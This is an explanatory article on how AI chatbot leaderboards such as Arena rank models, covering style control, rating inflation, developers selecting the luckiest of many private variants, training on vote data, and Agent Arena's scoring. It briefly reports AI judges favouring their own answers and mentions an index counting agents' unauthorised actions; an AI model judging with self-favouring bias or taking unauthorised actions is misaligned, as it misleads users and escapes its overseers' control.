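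If some pairs come up more often than others, the ranking may not even follow the Borda count. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied comparisons between possible results of a simulated robot pushing a cube. They drew most of the results from a language model's predictions, so some results appeared much more often than others. The best Bradley-Terry fit ranked the results differently from the Borda count in 107 of 153 situations. Arena's correction for uneven pairings should keep its ranking closer to the Borda order.

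### Different sites, different voters

The voters' effect on the ranking is hard to measure because a site that attracts different people also attracts different questions. Showdown's users had a median age of 31, and 89% had a college degree. About a third were in Asia and a quarter in North America. Coding made up only 12% of their prompts.

In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 53 points on Showdown, an expected win rate of about 58% in their battles. In an LMArena ranking published that November, which weighted eight fields equally, it trailed by 24 points, an expected win rate of 47%. Each model's margin of error was under 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. Differences between the voters may explain part of it, but the two sites also used different prompts, adjusted for style in different ways, and may have tested different versions of Gemini.

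The French government opened an arena called Compar:IA to the public in October 2024. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found a rank correlation of 0.79 between Compar:IA's raw ranking and Arena's for the 49 models on both. With only Arena's French prompts, the correlation was 0.78 for 40 models. Matching the language didn't bring the rankings closer together, which suggests that language isn't the main reason they differ, but the evidence is weak because the two correlations cover different sets of models.

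### How style control works

On Showdown, answers 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Style control is meant to separate this kind of preference from the rest of a model's rating.

The first step is to measure the length of each answer and count its headings, lists and pieces of bold text. The next is to subtract model B's figures from model A's and divide each difference by its standard deviation, so that the features are on a common scale. These differences then go into the Bradley-Terry formula, with one weight for each feature:

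log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + sum of (weight × style difference)

The fit estimates each model's strength, on a logarithmic scale, together with a weight for each style feature, such as the amount of bold. The leaderboard shows only the strengths, converted to rating points. These ratings represent how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. The fit can separate the effect of style from a model's strength because each model's formatting varies from one prompt to the next. If models tend to win more often when they use more bold than usual, bold gets a positive weight.

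For example, suppose that using one standard deviation more bold text multiplies a model's odds of winning by 1.19, which is equivalent to 30 rating points. If model A usually uses that much more bold text than model B and wins 54% of their battles, A leads by 30 points in the raw ratings but has no lead after controlling for style. Voters would still choose A 54% of the time, because the answers they see differ in formatting. A forecast of real votes has to include the effect of style as well as the style-controlled ratings.

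### Style in French votes

The figure of 1.19 comes from Zilinskas and colleagues' analysis of about 137,000 French votes on 116 models, excluding ties. They measured only the text visible when the person voted. The table shows how much the odds of winning rose with a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
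|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | not fitted | not fitted | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | not fitted | not fitted | +16.8% |

Most of the estimates shrink as other features are added to the fit, because long answers also tend to have more headings, lists and bold text. The data can't show exactly how much each of these contributes. Variety of vocabulary, measured as the share of different words within each stretch of 50 words, is almost unrelated to length, and its estimated effect is more stable. That effect could still partly reflect technical terms, which might indicate a more specific answer.

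Ratings that controlled for formatting had a correlation of 0.985 with the raw ratings, but some models moved many places in the ranking because so many have similar ratings. Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th and Mistral Small from 9th to 33rd, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. When the researchers also controlled for length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places.

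A model's rank depends as much on which controls are used as on whether any are used. On Compar:IA's live site in July 2026, switching on the site's own control for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first. Formatting control in the study raised it only 18 places, though the study used a somewhat different set of votes.

The effect of style also depended on the conversation. In a fit that included only formatting features, extra bold text raised the odds of winning by 30% when people voted after one question and by 7% when they voted after a longer exchange. The effect of vocabulary hardly changed. Voters may rely less on visual cues once they have seen more of each model's work. But people chose whether to continue, so those who did may have had different questions or tastes. The effect of bold text also varied by subject, from 15% for education to 64% for politics.

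### Whether style is a bias or part of quality

Style control removes a bias if bold text makes a poor answer look good, but it can also remove some of the quality that the ranking is supposed to measure. Headings and emphasis can make an answer more useful. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which such cues helped people remember and apply what they had learned. A longer answer may also be more complete, so controlling for length can have the same effect.

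Loading time raises the same problem. Showdown's voters tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th. This correction looks reasonable because nobody benefits from the wait itself. However, if the extra thinking improves the answers, the correction penalises the model for that improvement.

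Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether style control brought the French ranking closer to benchmarks that don't use votes. Across 38 models, the ranking's rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, was 0.72 without controls, 0.70 with formatting control and 0.64 with all the controls. Formatting control also slightly lowered the correlation with the six other benchmarks, though every difference could be due to chance. The results don't suggest that formatting control makes the ranking a better measure of ability, but the test is limited because the index had no score for GPT-5.3, one of the models that moved most. A stronger test would show voters the same content with different formatting.

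The more useful ranking depends on how the answers will be used. A company building a chat app with formatted text should probably look at the raw ranking, since its users, like the voters, will see the bold and headings. The controlled ranking makes more sense for a company that feeds the answers into another program. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish both.

### AI judges as voters

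Replacing people with AI judges changes the voter population completely. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. At that rate, a model that wins 40% of its battles with human voters would win 68% if it were the only judge, and its rating would be about 200 points higher. Some of this difference may come from the model making the same error as writer and judge, rather than from favouritism. For example, a model that has a date wrong may write the wrong date in its answer and then mark it as correct.

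AI judges also react to presentation. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a study in which researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University rewrote answers to change their presentation. The rewrites reversed an average of 28.6% of verdicts across five presentation features. The French data include no such experiment, although this one tested AI judges rather than people. Some reversals may have involved answers so similar in quality that any rewrite could have changed the verdict.

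Arena has trained a judge to imitate its voters. Arena (2026) added AutoEval scores to its leaderboards on 30 July, so that a new model can have a provisional rating before enough people have voted. AutoEval takes prompts and answers from real battles and has the new model answer the same prompts. A reward model trained on millions of votes scores each answer. AutoEval converts the difference between two scores into a probability, such as a 70% chance that a voter would prefer the new model's answer, which it counts as a fractional vote. The usual ranking method combines these votes with people's votes on the other models. Because each answer gets a single score, AutoEval's votes on any one prompt can't form a cycle.

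To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data through April 2026 and used it to rate models released later. These ratings had a rank correlation above 0.98 with ratings from human votes. AutoEval picked the better model in more than 90% of pairs with a rating gap above 10 points, and in every pair with a gap above 15. The text reward model was 8–10% more accurate at predicting votes than general-purpose AI judges such as GPT-5.

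These are good results for predicting Arena's ranking, but they aren't independent evidence that the ranking measures quality. If Arena's voters overrate long answers, a reward model that imitates them well will too. Arena also says that its users' idea of a good answer keeps changing, so the reward model needs recent votes to keep up.

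## Whether a rating keeps its meaning over time

Arena's top text score rose from 1169 in May 2023 to 1527 in November 2026. AI models clearly improved over those years, but ratings can also rise without an improvement in quality. This rating inflation has three main causes. The scale can shift as competitors come and go or conditions change. Developers can test several versions of a model and publish the one that scored highest, partly by luck. They can also train a model to win more votes without giving better answers. Collecting new votes after a model's release corrects for the luck but not for the other two causes.

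### How points enter and leave a chess pool

In chess, the winner of a game gains roughly as many points as the loser loses, so the total number of points changes mainly when players join or leave. Suppose ten equally strong players are all rated 1500, and an eleventh, just as strong, joins at 1200. After enough games, all eleven should be rated about 1473 (16,200 / 11). The original ten have each lost 27 points without playing any worse, which is called deflation. Inflation occurs if instead a weak player joins at 1500, drops to 1200 and gives up chess, because the other ten share the 300 points and gain 30 each.

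Sonas found signs of deflation in FIDE's records. Between 2010 and 2013, players whose first rating was in the 1100s gained an average of 22 points in their next 15 games. Their opponents became slightly underrated and took points from others in turn. Sonas also notes that the number of players rated 2200 or higher stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 on every January list from 2010 to 2024, even though the number of weaker players grew enormously and some of them should have become masters.

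However, Regan, Macieja and Haworth had forecast this plateau in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* without assuming any deflation. They fitted the number of masters to the S-shaped curve that biologists use for animal populations with limited food. The curve levelled off at about 22,250 masters, and there were already almost 21,000. The plateau alone therefore can't show whether ratings deflated.

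FIDE blamed deflation on the minimum rating of 1000, the formula for first ratings and changes to its 400-point rule. That rule treats any rating gap above 400 points as 400, which reduces how many points a strong favourite can lose. FIDE had limited the rule to one game per event. In March 2024 it lifted that limit and raised the minimum rating to 1400, according to FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024). At the same time, it introduced the one-time increase for players below 2000 and the new formula for first ratings.

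The one-time increase raised a player's rating from 1500 to 1700 overnight. Anyone who compared that player's February and March ratings would see a 200-point rise that did not come from better play. The rule changes should slow future deflation, but seven months later the independent analyst vladchess warned in *FIDE rating changes* that it was too early to infer long-term trends.

### Checking chess ratings against the moves

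In 1981 Anatoly Karpov led the world chess list with a rating of 2695. By the time Regan and colleagues wrote, 45 players were rated at least 2700. If a rating of 2700 is supposed to mark a contender for the world championship, ratings have inflated by definition. If it is supposed to mark a level of skill, ratings have inflated only if those 45 players were weaker than Karpov was in 1981. Ratings can't be used to check this, because they only measure players relative to each other.

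Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used a chess program to judge players' moves instead of their results. They found little or no rating inflation. The later paper with Macieja refined the method. Rybka 3 evaluated the reasonable moves in each position, and the researchers fitted two numbers to the moves that players of a given rating chose. One number describes how small a difference in value the players notice, and the other describes how reliably they avoid bad moves.

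Some games are harder than others, so the researchers then calculated how large an error such players would make per move, on average, in one common set of positions. They converted this expected error to the Elo scale:

rating from moves = 3571 − 15,413 × expected error

An expected error of 0.0624, for example, gives a rating of about 2610. The researchers set the conversion using games from 2006 to 2009 and applied it to older games between players with the same official ratings. The table shows their smoothed estimates.

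| Official rating of both players | Rating from moves, 1976–79 | 1991–94 | 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |

If ratings had inflated, earlier players would have played better than later players with the same rating, and the numbers would fall from left to right. From the first period to the last, they fall by about 20 points in the top two rows but rise by 29 and 47 points in the others. The estimates are accurate to ten points at best, so there is no sign of general inflation. The players rated above 2700 also matched or beat the quality of Karpov's moves at his peak. They had better databases and opening books than Karpov, but the researchers wanted to measure the quality of the moves regardless of what help players had in preparing them.

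A player's standing among rivals can differ a lot from the quality of their play. Sonas's historical ratings put Paul Morphy, the leading chess player of the late 1850s, well above 2700, but his moves suggest a rating below 2500, according to *Should these quantities be linear* (2023). Both ratings can be right, because Morphy was far ahead of his contemporaries but made more mistakes than a modern grandmaster. Arena's scores measure standing among rivals. Chess programs much stronger than any person provide an outside standard for the quality of play, but no such standard exists for a scene in a novel.

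### Anchors, changing prompts and retired models

AI models' scores depend on an arbitrary reference point, even though models don't exchange points as chess players do. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, an analysis of votes from April to July 2025, this "anchor" is Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model whose score is always 1114.

An anchor fixes one model's score, but the gaps between models can still change. A model that beats Mixtral in 76% of battles scores about 1314. If visitors start asking harder questions and the same model wins 85%, a fit to the new votes gives it 1415. Neither model has changed. The new score may be a fair measure of performance on the new questions, but it can't be compared with the old one.

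The mix of prompts on Arena has changed. By mid-2025, hard prompts made up 37% of the total and coding prompts 26%, both much higher than in earlier data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Some apparent changes, though, come from how prompts are labelled. The share of prompts that test instruction following, for example, dropped largely because LMArena had switched to a stricter AI model for sorting them.

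Changes to the site's design can also affect ratings. From May 2025, visitors could keep voting in the same conversation, with two new models each time. Both new models received the answer that had won the previous vote. Including these later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. The Gemini models' scores fell less when the earlier answer came from another Gemini model. A developer watching its model's score that summer could have mistaken the effect of the new design for a change in the model.

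Arena retires some models, which keep the results they got on old prompts while the remaining models face the new conditions. Singh and colleagues audited 243 public models from 42 developers, using data from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on Arena, so they have a stake in the outcome. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but the audit found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles. Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones.

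One simulation of the effect of retiring a model from a leaderboard used four models and two kinds of prompt. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on one kind and 20% on the other. The first 1,000 battles used mostly the prompts that suited B, and the next 1,000 used mostly the others. When D left halfway through, B kept its early wins and avoided the later losses, so it ranked higher than it would have if D had stayed, and the order of the whole group changed. The effect looks large because the models' strengths varied so much between prompts, so the simulation shows that retirement can change rankings but doesn't estimate how much it changes them on Arena.

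In another simulation, seven models played 2,000 battles, but only certain pairs could meet. The fitted ratings put the four weakest models in the wrong order. If the pool splits into groups with no battles between them, Bradley-Terry can't compare the groups at all. Such a split is unlikely on Arena as long as new models meet some older ones before the older ones leave, but comparisons across the years would be unreliable if only a few battles connected them.

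In its reply to the paper, Arena didn't dispute the retirements and promised to mark retired models clearly. It now keeps a public list of them.

### What the leaderboard history can show

In April 2026 Arena released its past leaderboards as a single dataset. It covers ten arenas, including text, search, coding and video, and gives the date of each leaderboard and separate rankings by category. Anyone can now check a model's rank on a given day, how long leaders stayed in first place, and how a model's score changed after its release.

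The average score of the top five text models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 in 2026. Taken at face value, a 500-point gap means that the 2026 leaders would beat the 2023 leaders in about 95% of battles. This estimate depends on a long chain of models released in between, and Arena's methods also changed during that period, including a switch to Bradley-Terry. Arena could test the estimate by bringing back some of the 2023 leaders to battle the new ones. If the new leaders won only 90% of these battles, the gap would be 382 points. About 200 decisive votes would probably be enough to distinguish a 90% win rate from a 95% one.

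*Arena AI Model ELO History* is an independent chart that updates daily from the dataset and helps users look for models that decline after release. The chart comes with a warning that Arena tests the raw models, while consumer apps add instructions and filters. Developers may also switch to cheaper, less precise versions of a model at busy times.

A line on such a chart can fall even if the developer didn't make the model worse, because new prompts may suit the model less or its first score may have been lucky. The dataset contains published scores rather than single votes, so users can't refit the ratings to tell these causes apart. But they could look at the average change across many models. If developers often publish lucky scores, newly listed models should tend to lose points, and those with many private variants should lose the most.

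### Picking the best of 27 variants

Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased Meta variants on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. The counts are approximate because they found the models by sampling battles and identified the makers by asking the models who had built them. They found another 16 Meta variants on the leaderboard for questions about images, and no unreleased variants from universities on the main leaderboard.

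Singh and colleagues described this as an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January. But Arena also promised to state "explicitly" in a future policy that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules weren't clear about this. The practice was common, as LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside some 400 public models.

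Testing many variants raises the published score even if all of them are equally good. Suppose Meta's 27 variants had the same true strength and each score had a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 votes per variant. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant would look about 20 points better than it is.

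The table gives the expected boost for other cases, using the rough formula for sampling error.

| Equal variants tested | Boost with 1,000 votes each | Boost with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, gave a boost of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points in the table. Singh and colleagues report much larger boosts: about 50 points for 20 variants and, in a summary box that is still in their paper, about 100 points for ten. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that such results depend entirely on how much the simulated scores vary, which Singh and colleagues had chosen themselves. The objection is fair, since a boost of 50 points from 20 variants requires the simulated scores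 to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a boost of 100 points from ten requires about 65.

Real variants of a model differ in quality, so their scores should vary by more than sampling error. Singh and colleagues entered two release candidates of Cohere's Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Two identical copies of the smaller Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052. Chance could easily produce that gap, yet four other models ranked between the two copies.

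Suppose the true strengths of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 15 points, with the same standard error of 10. The best score will be about 36 points above the average variant, of which about 25 are a real advantage with Arena's voters and 11 are luck. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. According to The Decoder, Arena also thinks it is good to fit models to the preferences of millions of people. That reasoning holds if the winning variant is more useful, but if it only flatters people more, its real 25-point advantage on Arena predicts little about its performance elsewhere.

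### When fresh votes remove the luck

Votes cast after the developer has chosen a variant are as likely to be unlucky as lucky. If Arena based the published score only on those votes, the boost from luck would disappear at once. If it keeps the earlier votes as well, the boost shrinks gradually:

remaining boost = original boost × old votes / (old votes + new votes)

If a model starts with 1,200 old votes and a 20-point boost, the boost falls to 10 points after 1,200 new votes and to 2 points after 10,800 new votes. Arena is therefore right that the bias tends to zero, but the boost is largest in a new model's first days, when the model gets the most attention.

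In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. In the same example, about 7.5 points of the score would still be due to luck at that stage if the old votes still counted. Under Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, any model tested before its release has a preliminary score until it has "enough" fresh votes, however many variants the developer tried.

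New votes help only if the released model is the same one Arena tested. They also can't correct for features that win votes without improving the answers, because new voters will tend to like the same features.

### Unequal access to data

Arena's battles also give developers data about what visitors ask. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt the model receives. When another company hosted the model, its developer often had only public data or could ask for 20% of the data from the model's battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source ones.

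Arena objected to an estimate of 8.8% for open models and put their share of battles at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about how "open" is defined, since the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%. The shares of OpenAI and Google are the same under either figure.

Part of the imbalance comes from how often Arena shows each model. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of all battles, while the highest rate for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. That is a reasonable motive, but the practice still gives the leading companies more data to help them stay ahead. Companies can also get more data by testing more private variants. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

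A developer could prepare for some of next month's prompts by studying this month's, because visitors repeat some of them. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close matches.

### Training on Arena's data

To measure how much this data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model. They gave each copy the same amount of training and varied only the share of examples from Arena, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. The researchers also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

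| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, the 112% gain that the paper reports. On the Elo scale, the model went from about 205 points behind Llama to level with it. Arena replied, correctly, that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a 112% gain on the live site. Singh and colleagues argue that the real advantage could be larger, because big companies have far more Arena data than the experiment used.

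"The Leaderboard Illusion" takes the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had adapted to Arena without improving in general. This is weak evidence, because a model can get better at answering open questions without scoring higher on multiple-choice ones, and Arena's data may have been better training for conversation than the data it replaced. A stronger test would have used open questions from people who don't visit Arena.

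Later results from Arena leave little doubt that training on votes can raise a live ranking. In October 2026 it reported that FLUX.2-dev, an image model, had reached second place on the text-to-image leaderboard after training on five million Arena votes. The training also rewarded images for meeting written criteria, so the votes may not account for the whole rise. In November Arena reported a gain of 50 points from a different kind of training, in which AI agents tried out the apps a model had built and supplied the reward. That gain probably reflects apps that work better. A rise in rating after such training is inflation only if voters like the model's output more but it is no better in other ways.

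### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version of its Maverick model on Arena's leaderboard was different from the one people could download. Meta had customised the leaderboard version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site.

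Votes from April to July 2025 allow a partial comparison of the experimental and downloadable versions. In the worked example that LMArena published with its ranking code, the experimental version ranks ninth with 1067 points. The downloadable version was also in the data but isn't in the top ten, so it scored no higher than the tenth model's 1061. The gap was therefore at least 6 points, but it could be larger because the example doesn't give the downloadable version's exact rank.

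Voters liked the experimental version's answers. Its high rank wasn't just luck, because all the votes in the example date from after the release and the margin of error was only about 8 points. But anyone who chose Llama 4 because of that rank got a different model from the one voters had rated.

Arena tightened its rules after this case. If a model appears on the leaderboard before its official release, the developer must now confirm in writing that the public version will be identical and publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. Models must also stay available for at least 30 days.

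Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant, limit each developer to about three private variants at a time, and retire the same share of proprietary and open models. Arena adopted none of these proposals, so a developer can still test 27 variants, withdraw 26 of them and keep those 26 scores private.

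## From chat votes to other kinds of work

Transfer is the degree to which a model's rank on a leaderboard predicts its rank on a different task. To measure it, rank the same models on both and calculate the rank correlation. The most common version, Spearman's, depends on how many places each of the *n* models moves:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

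If the top two of four models swap places and the other two stay put, the sum of squared rank differences is 2 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

A high correlation doesn't show that votes contain any special information about the task. Newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so any two sensible rankings will partly agree. A harder test is whether the leaderboard still predicts the task among models of equal general ability. Partial correlation estimates this from three ordinary correlations, between the leaderboard and the task (LT), the leaderboard and general ability (LG), and the task and general ability (TG):

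partial correlation = (LT − LG × TG) / √((1 − LG²) × (1 − TG²))

*TRUEBench* (2025), a benchmark of requests to a work assistant, has a rank correlation of 0.74 with Chatbot Arena, but over 0.9 with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. If the correlation between Arena and GPQA Diamond is 0.75, as Zilinskas and colleagues found for the French arena Compar:IA, then the partial correlation between TRUEBench and Arena, controlling for GPQA Diamond, is at most about 0.23. With only 24 to 31 models in the comparison, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. Someone who already knew the models' science scores would probably have learned little from Arena about how well they handle these requests. This is only a rough estimate, because the 0.75 comes from a different arena.

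### Ratings for one surface or one speed

Sport has the same problem when playing conditions change. Rafael Nadal won the French Open, played on clay, fourteen times but Wimbledon, played on grass, only twice. Chess players can be much better at slow games than fast ones, and FIDE publishes separate standard, rapid and blitz ratings.

A tennis rating for one surface is more relevant to the next match on that surface, but it is based on fewer matches. Suppose players' strength on grass typically differs from their overall strength by 60 points, and a player has had about 20 matches on grass. A grass-only rating then has a standard error of about 80 points, so it is less accurate for grass matches than a precise overall rating, which is typically off by 60 points. A blend of 36% grass rating and 64% overall rating has a typical error of 48 points, lower than either rating alone. After 80 matches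 on grass, the best weight for the grass rating rises to about 69% and the blend's typical error falls to 33 points.

These numbers are invented, but a company choosing an AI model faces the same problem. Its own trials are relevant but few, while a public leaderboard has plenty of data about somewhat different work. The company should usually combine the two, and rely more on its own trials as they accumulate.

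### Narrow fields and small samples

A leaderboard can transfer well over all models and still be of little use for choosing among the best. Suppose ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with scores on another task, and measure both in standard deviations. A model's task score is then 0.8 times its rating plus a part unrelated to the rating, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Among leaders whose ratings have only a quarter of the usual spread, the rating accounts for a spread of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, while the unrelated part is still 0.6. The correlation falls to:

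0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.32

This effect is called range restriction, and it is probably stronger on Arena than in the example. The top fifteen text models on 22 November 2026 had ratings with a standard deviation of about 10 points. If that were a quarter of the full list's spread, as in the example, the full list would have a standard deviation of only 40 points. The actual figure is probably larger, because the list includes ratings below 1,305. Studies that include many old, weak models will therefore report higher correlations than apply to someone choosing between this month's leaders.

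The second problem is having too few models. Millions of votes can make each rating precise, but the sample size for a correlation is the number of models. To get a 95% range, statisticians convert the correlation *r* to ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where *n* is the number of models. For a correlation of 0.5 among 15 models, this gives 0.55 ± 0.57, which converts back to a range from −0.02 to 0.81, so the leaderboard could predict performance on the task very well or not at all. Narrowing the range to about 0.4 to 0.6 would require about 220 models.

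*Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of conversations in European languages, compared its ranking of five models with several other rankings. Kendall's tau was 0.60 with LMArena, 0.40 with GPQA Diamond and 0.00 with BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Five models make only ten pairs, so 0.60 means that the rankings agreed on eight and disagreed on two. Two random rankings would agree at least that well about 12% of the time, so the study is right to call the figures descriptive.

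### Votes and capability benchmarks

Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA's raw ranking with seven measures of ability that don't use votes. The last column below applies the approximate formula to their figures.

| Benchmark | Models | Rank correlation | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (broad ability) | 38 | 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.84 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.87 |
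| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.70 | 0.24 to 0.90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.54 | −0.14 to 0.87 |
| LiveBench (mixed questions, regularly replaced) | 17 | 0.42 | −0.08 to 0.75 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.41 | −0.21 to 0.80 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 10 | 0.38 | −0.33 to 0.81 |

French votes clearly correlate with scores on the broad ability and science benchmarks. The correlations are lowest for the two coding benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that votes predict coding badly, because all seven ranges overlap. The lower correlations may also partly reflect range restriction, if mostly strong models have scores on those benchmarks.

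*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) reports a similar correlation with Chatbot Arena, up to 0.70, for private tests built from research papers. Since models can't have seen the questions in training, memorised answers don't explain the agreement. However, 0.70 is the best result from several kinds of test, so it probably overstates the agreement a little.

Preference votes seem to predict performance better when the new setting matches the conditions under which people voted. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), people voted on answers in Basque. The resulting ranks had a correlation above 0.80 with average scores on Basque benchmarks, and the correlation was particularly strong for tests written in Basque rather than translated from English. The correlation with English benchmarks was positive but not statistically significant,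 and there was no correlation with Spanish benchmarks on average. Some individual English and Spanish tests had large negative correlations, because training that improved a model's Basque made it worse in other languages.

### How Agent Arena scores models

Benchmarks like these mostly test one answer at a time. An agent works through a job in many steps, using tools such as web search and a command line. Agent Arena, which Arena opened on 4 June 2026, measures this kind of work without pairwise votes. A visitor describes a job, the site picks one model at random, and the visitor and model work on it together, sometimes for hundreds of turns. One early week had 128,244 sessions, averaging about 16 tool calls each. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5% of tasks, followed by research and planning.

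The first version of the ranking combined five signals:

- confirmed success, from the visitor's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for each task
- praise against complaint in the visitor's messages
- steerability, or whether the visitor accepted the agent's fix after correcting it
- recovery from errors on the command line
- tool hallucination, where the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist.

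Arena scores a model on each signal by subtracting the average outcome for all models from that model's outcome. If visitors confirmed success in 70% of a model's tasks and the average was 62%, the model would get +8 points. Arena then averages these scores into a single "net improvement". As in the text ranking, it weights sessions to correct for showing some models more often than others, and it gives recent sessions more weight.

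Random assignment makes this a real experiment. If visitors chose their own models, they might give the hardest jobs to the strongest ones, making those models look worse than they are. Random assignment offers less protection against bias when a signal leaves out some sessions. The original steerability score covered only what happened after a correction, so a model that got things right the first time received no credit. The command-line score had the same flaw because it left out sessions without errors. Arena fixed the steerability score on 30 September and the command-line score on 12 October, and the second change moved many models on the leaderboard. The success signal may still have a similar problem, because visitors who quietly give up don't necessarily click "disapprove".

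A larger revision followed on 18 November, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Arena's changelog. Arena retired the tool hallucination signal because leading models now rarely make that mistake. It also anchored the scores to a set of established models, so that adding a strong new model no longer lowers the other models' scores, and added six narrower indexes, including one for coding. The Alignment Index, which counts failures such as unauthorised actions, remains separate. After these revisions, a model's June and November scores can't be compared.

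The current index gives equal weight to the four remaining signals. Three of them depend on visitors' reactions, so Agent Arena still relies on human preference. But visitors now react to a finished spreadsheet or a program they can run, without a second answer to compare it with.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4

Seven models appear in both Arena's first agent ranking, as published in June, and MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), which ranks text models as of 8 April.

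| Model | Text rank, 8 April 2026 | Net improvement as an agent, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | +8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | +1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (High) | 6 | +8.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | −9.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 14 | +3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | +4.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 29 | −14.6% |

The rank correlation is 0.5, but with only seven models the 95% range runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. Comparing individual pairs of models can be more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked above GPT-5.4 in text and below it as an agent, though the evidence for one of these results is stronger than for the other.

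According to the anonymous tracker insidejob (2026), Gemini led in text by 9 points that April, which means winning about 51% of battles. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* gives margins of error of about 6 points for leading text models that spring. If both models had that margin, the margin of error on their difference would be 8.5 points, only just smaller than Gemini's lead.

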